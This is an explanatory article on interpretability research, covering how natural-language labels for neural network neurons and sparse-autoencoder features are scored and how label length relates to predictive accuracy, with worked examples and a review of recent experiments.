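# Explanation Length and Predictive Accuracy in Interpretability

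## How explanations of network components are written and scored

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. The descriptions can be English phrases, formulas, computer programs or mathematical proofs. Researchers judge them mostly by predictive accuracy, meaning how well someone who has only the explanation can predict the behaviour it explains on data not used to write it. More accurate explanations tend to be longer, because conditions and exceptions take words to state, but people still have to read them.

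The smallest unit that researchers usually explain is a neuron. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token each neuron computes one number, its activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is high. A two-word label would be enough for a neuron that fired only on French text. But Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons fire in several very different contexts, so a short label is bound to be wrong in some of them.

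For that reason, much of the field has moved from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (a fixed weighted mix of many neurons) that researchers hope stands for one concept. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network in two halves. The encoder turns the activations at a token into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each position in the list corresponds to one feature, and the number there is that feature's activation at the token, so researchers can label a feature just as they would a neuron. The word "component" covers both neurons and features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the activations of GPT-4 with 16 million features, too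 many to label by hand.

### The explain-and-score pipeline

The standard way to automate the labelling dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). They ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron fired at every token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, the explainer, the five excerpts with the highest activations as a list of tokens and activations, and it wrote a short label. GPT-4 also served as the scorer, using the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token of fresh excerpts. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real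 activations.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons, and most of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that humans still wrote better labels than GPT-4. It also listed the use of short labels as a limitation, because some neurons may behave in ways that are "impossible to describe succinctly".

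Recent studies no longer use GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 neurons, but they still use an explainer and a scorer. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini in both roles for SAE features and gives the scorer an easier task, predicting only whether the activation passes a threshold. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ask Google's Gemini Flash for one or two sentences based on the ten strongest excerpts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, write one-sentence labels, with each scoring only the other's labels. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra predict from an explanation which of two images activates a feature more. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses agents that revise a label over several rounds. Labels have stayed short,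 and the research group EleutherAI measured an average of about 30 tokens per label in its own pipeline.

### One feature and three labels

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that sorts text into cases where the feature should fire and cases where it should not. In its example, a feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad because it also covers bus stops and pit stops, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

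Precision and recall distinguish these errors. Precision is how often the feature fires when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the feature fires. Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two in one number. It is the number of cases where the label applies and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

Suppose a sample of one million tokens contains "stop" 1,000 times: 60 times after "don't", 40 times after "won't" and 900 times elsewhere. The feature fires on exactly the 100 cases after "don't" or "won't".

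| Label | Words | Cases where the label applies | Cases where the feature also fires | Precision | Recall | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "stop" | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 3 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the one-word label, precision is 100/1,000 and recall is 100/100. IoU is 100/(1,000 + 100 − 100), because the 100 shared cases should count only once. The three-word label misses all 40 cases after "won't", so its precision is 60/60, its recall is 60/100 and its IoU is 60/(60 + 100 − 60). Only the five-word label gets every case right.

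Each of the shorter labels gets a perfect score on one measure, so precision or recall alone cannot identify the right label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, built two tests on this observation. They started with a correct concept for each neuron, then either deleted about half of the cases where the concept applied or added as many wrong cases as there were correct ones, and checked whether the score fell. Recall never fell when wrong cases were added, and precision stayed the same or rose after more than half of the deletions. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU and correlation.

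### What the scores measure

The score that Bills and colleagues introduced is now called simulation. It measures how well a label predicts how strongly the component fires at each token, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the label is no help at all. In the invented sample, if the scorer applied each label perfectly and the feature fired with the same strength each time, the correlation would be about 0.32 for "stop" and 0.77 for "stop after don't". The lower score for the broad label seems reasonable.

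Nobody computes the correlation over a whole corpus. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the original score came from ten excerpts, five of the strongest and five random ones, and a random excerpt seldom contains the case that would show a label is too broad. Even in the invented sample, where "stop" is unusually common, five random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain no stray "stop" about three times in four, and the one-word label would then get a perfect score.

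Huang and colleagues also measured how serious this problem was in practice. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and built test sentences for each. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50. Among these labels, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The correlation is probably less informative than it seems because all 300 labels had original scores in a narrow range at the top, but the low precision and recall are harder to explain that way.

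Simulation also uses far more tokens than a method called detection. EleutherAI counted about 24,000 prompt tokens to score five examples by simulation and fewer than 800 by detection. In detection, the scorer answers yes or no to whether the component fires anywhere in a text, rather than making a prediction for each token. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the label describes American football positions, specifically the tight end. The scorer should answer yes to a sentence about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. Researchers often report the result as AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen text where the component fires above a randomly chosen text where it doesn't, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

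Random non-firing text makes detection too easy for broad labels. Scored token by token on the invented sample, "stop" has an AUC above 0.999 and "stop after don't" has an AUC of 0.80, the reverse of their order by IoU. The 900 false alarms from "stop" barely lower its AUC because there are almost a million tokens on which the feature does not fire. Harder negatives help. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 texts in which a similar feature fires but the feature itself does not.

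Fuzzing is detection at the level of single words, and tests how well a label identifies the words a component fires on. The scorer receives texts with certain words marked, some correctly and some at random, and judges whether the marks fit the label. With the football label, the scorer should accept marks around "tight end" and reject marks around "about". Fuzzing can also be scored with AUC, on the same scale. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation scores, compared with 0.44 between detection and simulation.

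Extra words raise these scores only if they help predict when the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues give a nine-word label about feminine pronouns and nouns that scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Their rambling 29-word label for a different feature, about nouns for people, places, ideas and much else, scores 0.68 and 0.56.

Purity, a measure from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), instead tests whether the concept in the label is present when the component fires strongly. A language model rates ordinary texts for how clearly they express the concept. Researchers drop the doubtful cases, rank the rest by activation and compute average precision, which is close to 1 when texts that express the concept fill the top of the ranking. The label "Stop after don't" would score lower because the feature also fires strongly after "won't".

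A label that is too broad can still score well. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt" and had high purity. The fault showed up in a separate test, in which a language model writes new sentences from the label and researchers check whether the feature fires on them. Van der Ben and colleagues found that all four scores also change with details of the pipeline, such as which excerpts are in the sample.

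### Explaining a single activation

A label for a component has to describe when that component fires on any text, including unseen text. Some explanations instead describe the information in the full list of activations at one token of one text. Such a description only has to be accurate for that token, but it is often a few short paragraphs long because the activations can carry many pieces of information.

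Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write these descriptions with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA is a pair of language models trained together, one to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had just written the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's text for the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the text to be about a mouse and shifted the model's state in the corresponding direction, which changed the rhyme in roughly half of the attempts.

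The score for this kind of explanation is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). It measures how much of the state the second model can recover from the text:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (mean squared distance of the real activations from their average)

Always guessing the average activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate reach 0.6 to 0.8.

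Text with a high FVE can still be false. In an experiment from *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA for a small open model began its training on deliberately false descriptions. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but more than 99% of its claims were still implausible. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and that word may give the second model most of the information it needs.

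A short explanation of a component or a single state is quick to read and check, but it tends to cover cases it shouldn't or leave out information that matters. A longer one can predict more, but it takes longer to read and contains more claims to verify. The usual scores measure only accuracy. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current methods ignore length, although they believe shorter explanations are generally more useful.

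## What makes an explanation long or complex

Counting words was enough to rank the three labels for "stop" because all three were phrases of the same kind. Word counts are less useful for comparing a phrase with a formula, a program or a list of active features. Researchers count something different in each case but tend to call the result "length" or "complexity". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of automatic metrics for explanations of AI systems, lists 51 papers that measure an explanation's size. Depending on the type of explanation, these papers count words or sentences, rules and the conditions in each rule, nodes in a decision tree, or bytes in a file.

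### What researchers count

The label *"stop" after "don't" or "won't"* is five words long. As a logical formula, it has three basic concepts: the current word is "stop", the previous word is "don't", and the previous word is "won't". As a program, it might take one line or six, depending on the programmer's style.

A label's size in bits depends on a code, which is an agreed way of turning messages into strings of 0s and 1s. If the writer and the reader share a numbered list of 65,536 words, each word takes 16 bits, so a five-word label takes 80. A code with shorter strings for common words would probably shorten the label.

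Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function, so it doesn't depend on a programmer's style. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies it to explanations by treating an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. Changing the programming language changes the shortest length by at most roughly the length of a translator, because a program in one language will run in another if a translator is included. Rao regards this difference as negligible for sufficiently complex functions. Labels are not that complex, though, since 30 tokens at 16 bits each come to 480 bits, and a translator could easily be longer. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice any program written to compute the function gives only an upper bound.

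Researchers usually measure the length of a sparse autoencoder's explanation by L0, the number of features active at a token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar count for a network's weights. It splits the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and trains the split so that as few pieces as possible matter on any one input. These counts measure how many parts a reader has to look at in a single case, but not the total number of parts or how hard each one is to understand.

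### Cases where the measures disagree

Some very short programs take too many steps to follow by hand. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries and fits in under 50 bits. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest a machine of this size can run from a blank tape before halting is 47,176,870 steps. A person doing one step per second, day and night, would need about a year and a half. The table is a short and perfectly accurate explanation of what ends up on the tape, but nobody could use it to predict that result without a computer.

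Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this problem to the assumption of an observer with unlimited computing power. One of their examples is the pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a short secret seed into a long string. By definition, no efficient algorithm without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers believe such generators exist. Another example is Conway's Game of Life, where a few fixed rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An unlimited observer could predict the grid from the rules alone, but a limited one does better by also learning about the objects that emerge from them, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, so the longer description is more useful. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with limited computing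 power can extract from data.

A long list can be easy to use. Suppose a feature fires on 200 unrelated surnames and its label lists them all alphabetically. The label is long by most measures and hard to compress, but anyone can check a name against it in seconds. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people using sets of rules and found that an extra line added about one second and an extra concept about six. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when recurring conditions had their own names and definitions than when the rules spelled them out.

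Technical terms depend most on what the reader already knows. "Base64" is a one-word label that is useful only to readers who know it as a way of writing files in ordinary characters. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words for the concepts that AI systems use, since the alternative may be to explain a concept "in a paragraph or a book each time". They also warn that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

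The reader needs to read a definition only once, so it adds a fixed length, much like the translator between programming languages. If a 300-word definition lets one word replace a 20-word phrase, each use saves 19 words, and the total is shorter from the 16th use onward. For a term that appears in only one label, writing out the phrase takes fewer words.

Researchers often use entropy to score the complexity of heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a model. Entropy is low when the marks are concentrated in a few places and high when they are spread evenly. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that this can penalise correct explanations of aerial and satellite images. If forest fills the whole image, an accurate heat map may have to cover all of it, and will score as more complex than one that marks a single tree.

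### The error-complexity curve

Rao defines the trade-off between accuracy and complexity exactly. Let f be the model and g an explanation that makes predictions for the same inputs. K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g, and E(f, g) is its error, which can be the average over inputs or the error on the worst input. The least error reachable at complexity k is

ε(k) = min { E(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

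and the least complexity that reaches error δ is

κ(δ) = min { k : some g with K(g) ≤ k has E(f, g) ≤ δ }

There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so one of them must have the smallest error. The functions ε and κ describe the same curve, since ε(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ(δ).

The best reachable error cannot rise as k grows. The proof takes two lines:

1. If k₁ < k₂, every explanation with K(g) ≤ k₁ also has K(g) ≤ k₂.
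2. The minimum over a larger set cannot exceed the minimum over a smaller set inside it, so ε(k₂) ≤ ε(k₁).

The proof doesn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so it also holds when length is measured in words, lines of code, or bits under a fixed code. Suppose the three labels for "stop" are the only candidates and the error is 1 − IoU. The lowest possible error is 0.90 with a limit of one or two words, 0.40 with three or four, and 0 with five or more. Keeping the error to at most 0.5 takes at least three words, and keeping it to at most 0.1 takes at least five.

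The proof doesn't establish how steep the curve is. It could be flat for hundreds of words and then drop. Rao's impossibility theorems, which come later, concern how far above zero the curve must stay for short explanations.

### Why more words can still hurt

The result covers only the best explanation within each length limit, which a real explainer may not find. Rao's summary, "longer explanations are not less accurate than shorter ones", is false if taken literally. For example, a seven-word label about bus stops in large cities is longer than the label "'stop' after 'don't'" and much less accurate.

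An explainer given ten excerpts can fill a longer label with details that those excerpts happen to share. Each added claim could also be wrong. The wording of the request matters too, because the explainer can write a five-word label when asked for at most 50 words, but not when asked for exactly 50.

Readers can also lose accuracy when the text gets longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. This is probably not a serious problem for a 30-token label, but it could matter more for a scorer that receives pages of explanation at once. Newer models may be less affected.

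Adding true information doesn't always help either. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a reader predicted a model's answers using an explanation that named the one, two or three most influential parts of the input. In one format, explanations helped on average, but naming more parts did not make them more helpful. Explanations that named whole sentences were more useful than those that named single tokens, regardless of the number of parts. The choice of unit seems to have mattered more than the amount of information.

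None of this contradicts the curve, even if the error is the mistakes that a particular, easily confused reader makes after seeing a text. The texts of at most 50 words include all the texts of at most five, so the best result with a 50-word limit is at least as good as the best with a five-word limit. If a longer explanation scores worse in an experiment, a better text existed within the limit and the explainer did not produce it.

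### Structural cost and interpretation cost

A word count treats an explanation as a single object. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add up the costs of its parts instead. They describe a model as a wiring diagram, with boxes for the components and wires for what passes between them. Their measure, compositional description length, is a sum of two costs in bits:

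compositional description length = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost covers the function that each part of the model computes and how the parts connect. It depends only on the model and on how researchers have divided it up. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe those functions in concepts the reader already has. For example, a function that involves base64 takes more bits to explain to someone who has never heard of base64.

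Gauderis and colleagues calculate the representation cost of a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. They count 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire.

| Way of dividing the classifier | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Wiring bits | Parameter bits | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
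| Animal and colour parts, with a link between them | 10 | 208 | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour parts, with no link | 9 | 200 | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

Removing the link saves bits no matter how many bits the code assigns to each box, wire or parameter, because it leaves fewer of all three. Whether dividing up the matrix saves bits depends on the code. If each box or wire took 55 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would take fewer bits than the divided version with the link.

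The main theorem is that the shortest description of the explanation is never longer than the compositional description length. Someone who knows the model's parts and wiring can derive what the whole model computes, and if they also know how to translate that into the reader's concepts, they can derive the explanation. Descriptions of the parts, the wiring and the translation are therefore enough to produce the explanation, so its shortest description cannot need more bits than they do.

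Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper bound on the explanation's length. The explanation may already be far shorter than that bound, in which case it need not get any shorter. The theorem also doesn't limit reading time, since a 50-bit program can still take a year and a half to follow. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of people, and suggest epiplexity as a possible replacement.

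The bits needed to interpret a model are harder to measure than the bits needed to represent it, and the worked example gives no number for them. Gauderis and colleagues argue only that removing the link does not increase them. In general, dividing a model into simpler parts reduces the total only if it saves more bits of representation than it adds in interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that dividing a model never increases the total under a code in which structures that take fewer bits to represent are also easier to interpret. But to build such a code, someone would already have to know which structures people find easy to interpret.

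### Conciseness as an explanatory virtue

A short explanation takes less time to read. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also values simplicity as an explanatory virtue, a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. The paper's list of virtues draws on several philosophers of science. Simplicity comes from Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, along with accuracy, consistency, scope and fruitfulness (success on new data).

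They distinguish three kinds of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, so L0 measures it. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone with a given background theory. They use "complexity" to mean Kolmogorov complexity. They consider parsimony the weakest because it counts a very complicated entity and a very simple one equally. Conciseness avoids that problem, but it depends on the background theory, just as the value of the label "base64" depends on what the reader knows.

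Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity among the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, together with fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. Adding an exception to a label improves this score only if the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity.

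The value of simplicity is clearest in an extreme case, the full record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is accurate and falsifiable, and it gives the causes of the output step by step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still don't consider it a good explanation, partly because it compresses nothing.

The explanation most likely to be true may differ in length from the one people find most convincing. Fürnkranz (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argues that longer explanations can be more convincing, and reports a weak preference for longer rules in some domains. If so, asking readers which explanation they find more plausible is a poor way to find the simplest one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field has not yet settled on a suitable measure of simplicity.

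### One label or the whole set

Shortening each label can make the whole set longer. Suppose a larger SAE replaces the "stop" feature, whose label is five words long, with two features, one for "stop" after "don't" and one for "stop" after "won't". This is called feature splitting. Each new label is only three words long, but the two labels total six words.

Splitting can also make every label longer. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a small SAE has a feature for base64, while a larger one has separate features for digits in base64, letters in base64 and ASCII characters in base64. Three labels with ten words in total replace a one-word label. "Base64" was already a single concept, so each new label needed a qualifier, whereas the "stop" label listed two alternatives, so splitting it removed an "or".

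The number of active features can fall even when the total number of features rises. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) considers two yes-or-no features, A and B, that are sometimes active together. An SAE can replace them with three features that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both. At most one is active at a time, so L0 goes down, but there is one more feature to label. The total number of bits may go up or down, depending on how often A and B occur together.

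The extra labels may not describe anything new in the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that splitting may improve an SAE's training objective without uncovering more features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that this kind of method inevitably splits concepts that form a hierarchy. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting when they decompose weights instead of activations.

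A full set of labels can be very long even when each label is short. Labels for the 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE would total about 480 million tokens at EleutherAI's average of about 30 tokens per label. If 50 of those features were active at a particular token, their labels would total only 1,500 tokens. Someone investigating a single output could manage that, but someone looking for every feature related to deception would have to search the full set.

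## What longer prose labels gain

Doubling the length of every label for the GPT-4 SAE would add 480 million tokens to the full set, and there is little evidence on how much this would improve the labels. Researchers mostly compare explainers that differ in several ways, so the method with longer labels often also uses a better model or more testing. Two experiments from 2026 come closer to isolating length because they changed the word limit but kept the same features and explainer. Raising the limit improved one score by about three percentage points. Lowering it to ten words reduced some scores and left others roughly unchanged.

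### Limits of 15, 30 and 60 words

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, had an explainer label 2,240 features from 28 SAEs three times, with limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. For each feature, they sorted texts by how strongly the feature fired and showed the explainer the 20 strongest, without the activation values. To score a label, they formed high, middle and low groups of 20 from the remaining texts. A judge read the label and one text from each group, then tried to rank the three texts by activation. The score was the share of 20 questions in which the judge got the whole order right. Guessing would score one in six, or 17%.

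The results below separate dominant features from the rest. A feature's dominance is its share of the SAE's total activation at a token, averaged over many tokens. The dominant features are the top quarter of each SAE's features by dominance.

| Word limit | Average words written | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, dominant features | Accuracy, other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
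| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% | 56.6% | 61.4% |

(The last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and the gaps that Zhang and Wang report, which are 4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 points.)

Quadrupling the word limit from 15 to 60 lengthened the labels by only about half, because the explainer exceeded the 15-word limit by eight words and used little more than half of the 60-word limit. The experiment therefore compares medium-length labels with somewhat longer ones. In that range, an extra word gained about a quarter of a point, but the experiment provides no evidence about labels of five words or a hundred.

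Some of the gain may come from fewer truncated labels rather than from length, because the cap on the explainer's output also rose, from 40 tokens to 80 and then 160. A 23-word label is roughly 30 tokens, so some labels in the shortest condition could have hit the cap and stopped mid-sentence. The task description also doesn't mention shuffling the texts. If the strongest text always came first, a judge that tended to answer "first, second, third" would do well with any label. That would inflate all three accuracies, though probably not the differences between them.

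Zhang and Wang give no margin of error for the overall gain, but their other intervals allow a rough estimate. The change in the gap between dominant and other features, from the shortest labels to the longest, has a margin of about 2.2 points either way. That comparison sets 560 features against 1,680. If features vary independently, the margin for an average over all 2,240 is smaller by a factor of

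√(1/2,240) / √(1/560 + 1/1,680) ≈ 0.43

or about one point. The total gain of 2.9 points is then probably more than sampling noise. The second step alone, from 58.9% to 60.2%, is only slightly larger than the margin.

### Why dominant features did not catch up

The experiment tested whether dominant features have worse labels because they fire in several unrelated contexts and 15 words are too few to list them all. If so, dominant features should gain the most from a higher limit. They gained about as much as the others, and the gap was 0.25 points wider at 60 words than at 15. The interval for that change runs from 2.5 points wider to 1.9 points narrower, so the higher limit could have narrowed the gap slightly but not closed it.

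This is surprising, because another of Zhang and Wang's tests suggests that extra words, such as an "or" like the one in the "stop" example, should help dominant features more. They trained SAEs on synthetic data where they knew the true concepts, and checked which description matched each feature best. Dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best single concept and 0.62 with the best pair joined by "or", compared with 0.27 and 0.36 for other features.

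One possible reason it didn't is that the explainer sees only the 20 strongest texts for each feature. If a second context produces weaker activations, it may never appear among those texts, and it will then be left out of the label whatever the word limit. The explainer was also a small open model, Mistral-7B, which served as the judge too, but using a stronger explainer did not remove the gap. On six SAEs, Zhang and Wang tried every combination of Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge. The average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points and was largest when GPT-5.6 Sol did both jobs.

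Their data also show why an experiment on length has to use the same features at every length. Among dominant features, low-scoring labels averaged 23.9 words and high-scoring labels 22.3. Among the least dominant features, the averages were 23.3 and 22.1. This is probably because features with no clear pattern are hard to label well and also take more words to describe. Comparing labels across different features could therefore make extra words look harmful even if they aren't.

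### A limit of ten words

Van der Ben and colleagues shortened labels instead. They were comparing two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, and wanted to check whether GPT-4o mini's tendency to write more affected the comparison. They replaced the usual request for one or two sentences with a ten-word limit, using SAE features from the small research model Pythia-160M and the larger Swiss model Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash was the scorer in every case.

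Their text and the caption of their figure describe the results differently:

| Score | Apertus-8B | Pythia-160M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Falls for both explainers, according to both text and caption | Hardly changes according to the text; the caption reports a fall without separating the models |
| Detection | Falls according to the text; hardly changes according to the caption | Hardly changes |
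| Fuzzing | Hardly changes according to the caption | Hardly changes according to the caption |
| Purity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The disagreement about detection is hard to settle because none of the paper's tables lists the capped scores. The only drop reported in both the text and the caption is in simulation scores on Apertus-8B.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that fuzzing may be the score least sensitive to detail. A simpler explanation is that uncapped fuzzing scores averaged between 0.52 and 0.56, barely above chance, so shorter labels could hardly lower them.

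"Hardly changes" is also consistent with a small effect. The comparison of explainers used about 260 features per model. At the spread the paper reports for Pythia-160M, the average difference between two sets of simulation scores would have a margin of error of two or three points (one point is 0.01), and the margin for detection would be between half a point and one point. A loss as large as Zhang and Wang's gain could therefore go unnoticed in the simulation scores.

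The uncapped scores are weak evidence that length matters for simulation. GPT-4o mini, which wrote longer labels, averaged 0.709 on Apertus-8B, compared with 0.672 for Gemini Flash. On Pythia-160M the difference was smaller, 0.753 against 0.740, and on detection the two explainers were within 0.01 of each other on both models. This pattern is consistent with the results under the ten-word limit, but it could also come from any other difference between the explainers that affects simulation more than detection.

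### Which scores reward detail

Shortening a label should lower simulation scores more than detection scores. Knowing the topic is often enough to tell texts that activate a feature from random ones, but not to predict the activation on each token.

Take a feature that fires at strength 10 on the equals sign in "Solve for x: x = 7." and at strength 5 on the "x" just before it. Suppose the sample is this text, which has eight tokens counting the colon and full stop, and an eight-token text about the weather on which the feature never fires. If the scorer follows each label exactly, the scores are:

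| Label | Words | Detection (AUC) | Simulation (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| algebra | 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| equals signs in algebra | 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| equals signs in algebra, half as strongly the variable before | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three extra words raise the simulation score by 0.53 and the next six raise it by 0.11, but none of them affect detection. They would affect detection if the negatives were harder. For example, if the second text were about algebra but had no equals sign, the one-word label would also fail at detection.

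The scoring prompt can make simulation coarser. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues print calls for a single rating from 0 to 10 for each text, although their description of the method refers to individual tokens. With one rating per text, all three algebra labels would get the same score on this sample. A longer label could still help distinguish strongly activating texts from weakly activating ones, but where in the text the activation occurs would no longer matter.

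Zhang and Wang tested directly whether scoring methods are sensitive to activation strength, using labels of comparable length. They generated 80 synthetic features that fire strongly in one kind of scene, moderately in a second and not at all in a third. For each feature, they wrote a correct label and a false one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. The ranking task gave the correct label the higher score for all 80 features. A version of simulation with activations sorted into bins did so for 67, and scores based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22. Both labels describe the feature as firing in the same scenes, so yes-or-no answers provide little basis for distinguishing them. Their fuzzing-style score gave the false label the higher score more often than the correct one.

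So a sentence about activation strength can be accurate and useful without improving the detection score. It does help on the ranking task, but Zhang and Wang's explainer was poorly equipped to write one because it had no access to activation values and its instructions ruled out words such as "often" and "rarely". With a higher word limit, it could list more triggers but had little basis for saying which were stronger. An explainer with access to the values might have gained more than three points from the same extra words.

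### How much the scores vary anyway

A gain of one to three points matters only if scores vary by less than that when researchers change some other part of the pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score after such a change. They treat values below 0.5 as poor.

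Rewording the labels without changing their meaning gave an ICC of 0.86 for simulation on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B. Detection did about as well, but the ICC for fuzzing was only 0.24 and 0.27. The researchers also made five random draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest, then wrote and scored a new label for each draw. In this test, the ICC fell to about zero for simulation on both models, and to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection.

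For one feature, three of the five draws produced the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The label's simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 each time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring. Detection is also a coarse measure for a single feature. The scorer gives yes-or-no answers on ten firing and ten non-firing texts, so the score moves in steps of 0.05, and a change of 0.01 in the average means one different answer for every five features.

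An experiment on explanation length compares averages over many features, which can be steadier than individual scores. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest averages that van der Ben and colleagues report, in units of 0.01.

| Score | Five draws, Pythia-160M | Five draws, Apertus-8B | Four wordings, Pythia-160M | Four wordings, Apertus-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 64.6 | 58.7 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
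| Detection | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Purity | 32.1 | 32.7 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Simulation scores differ too much between draws for sampling noise to be the explanation, because each average covers well over 100 features. The pattern is also almost the same for both models, with the third draw highest and the fifth lowest. That suggests a common cause in the set-up, perhaps in how each draw selects or orders its texts. Its effect should largely cancel out if the long and short labels are tested on the same texts. Otherwise, a three-point difference in simulation is not evidence that label length matters.

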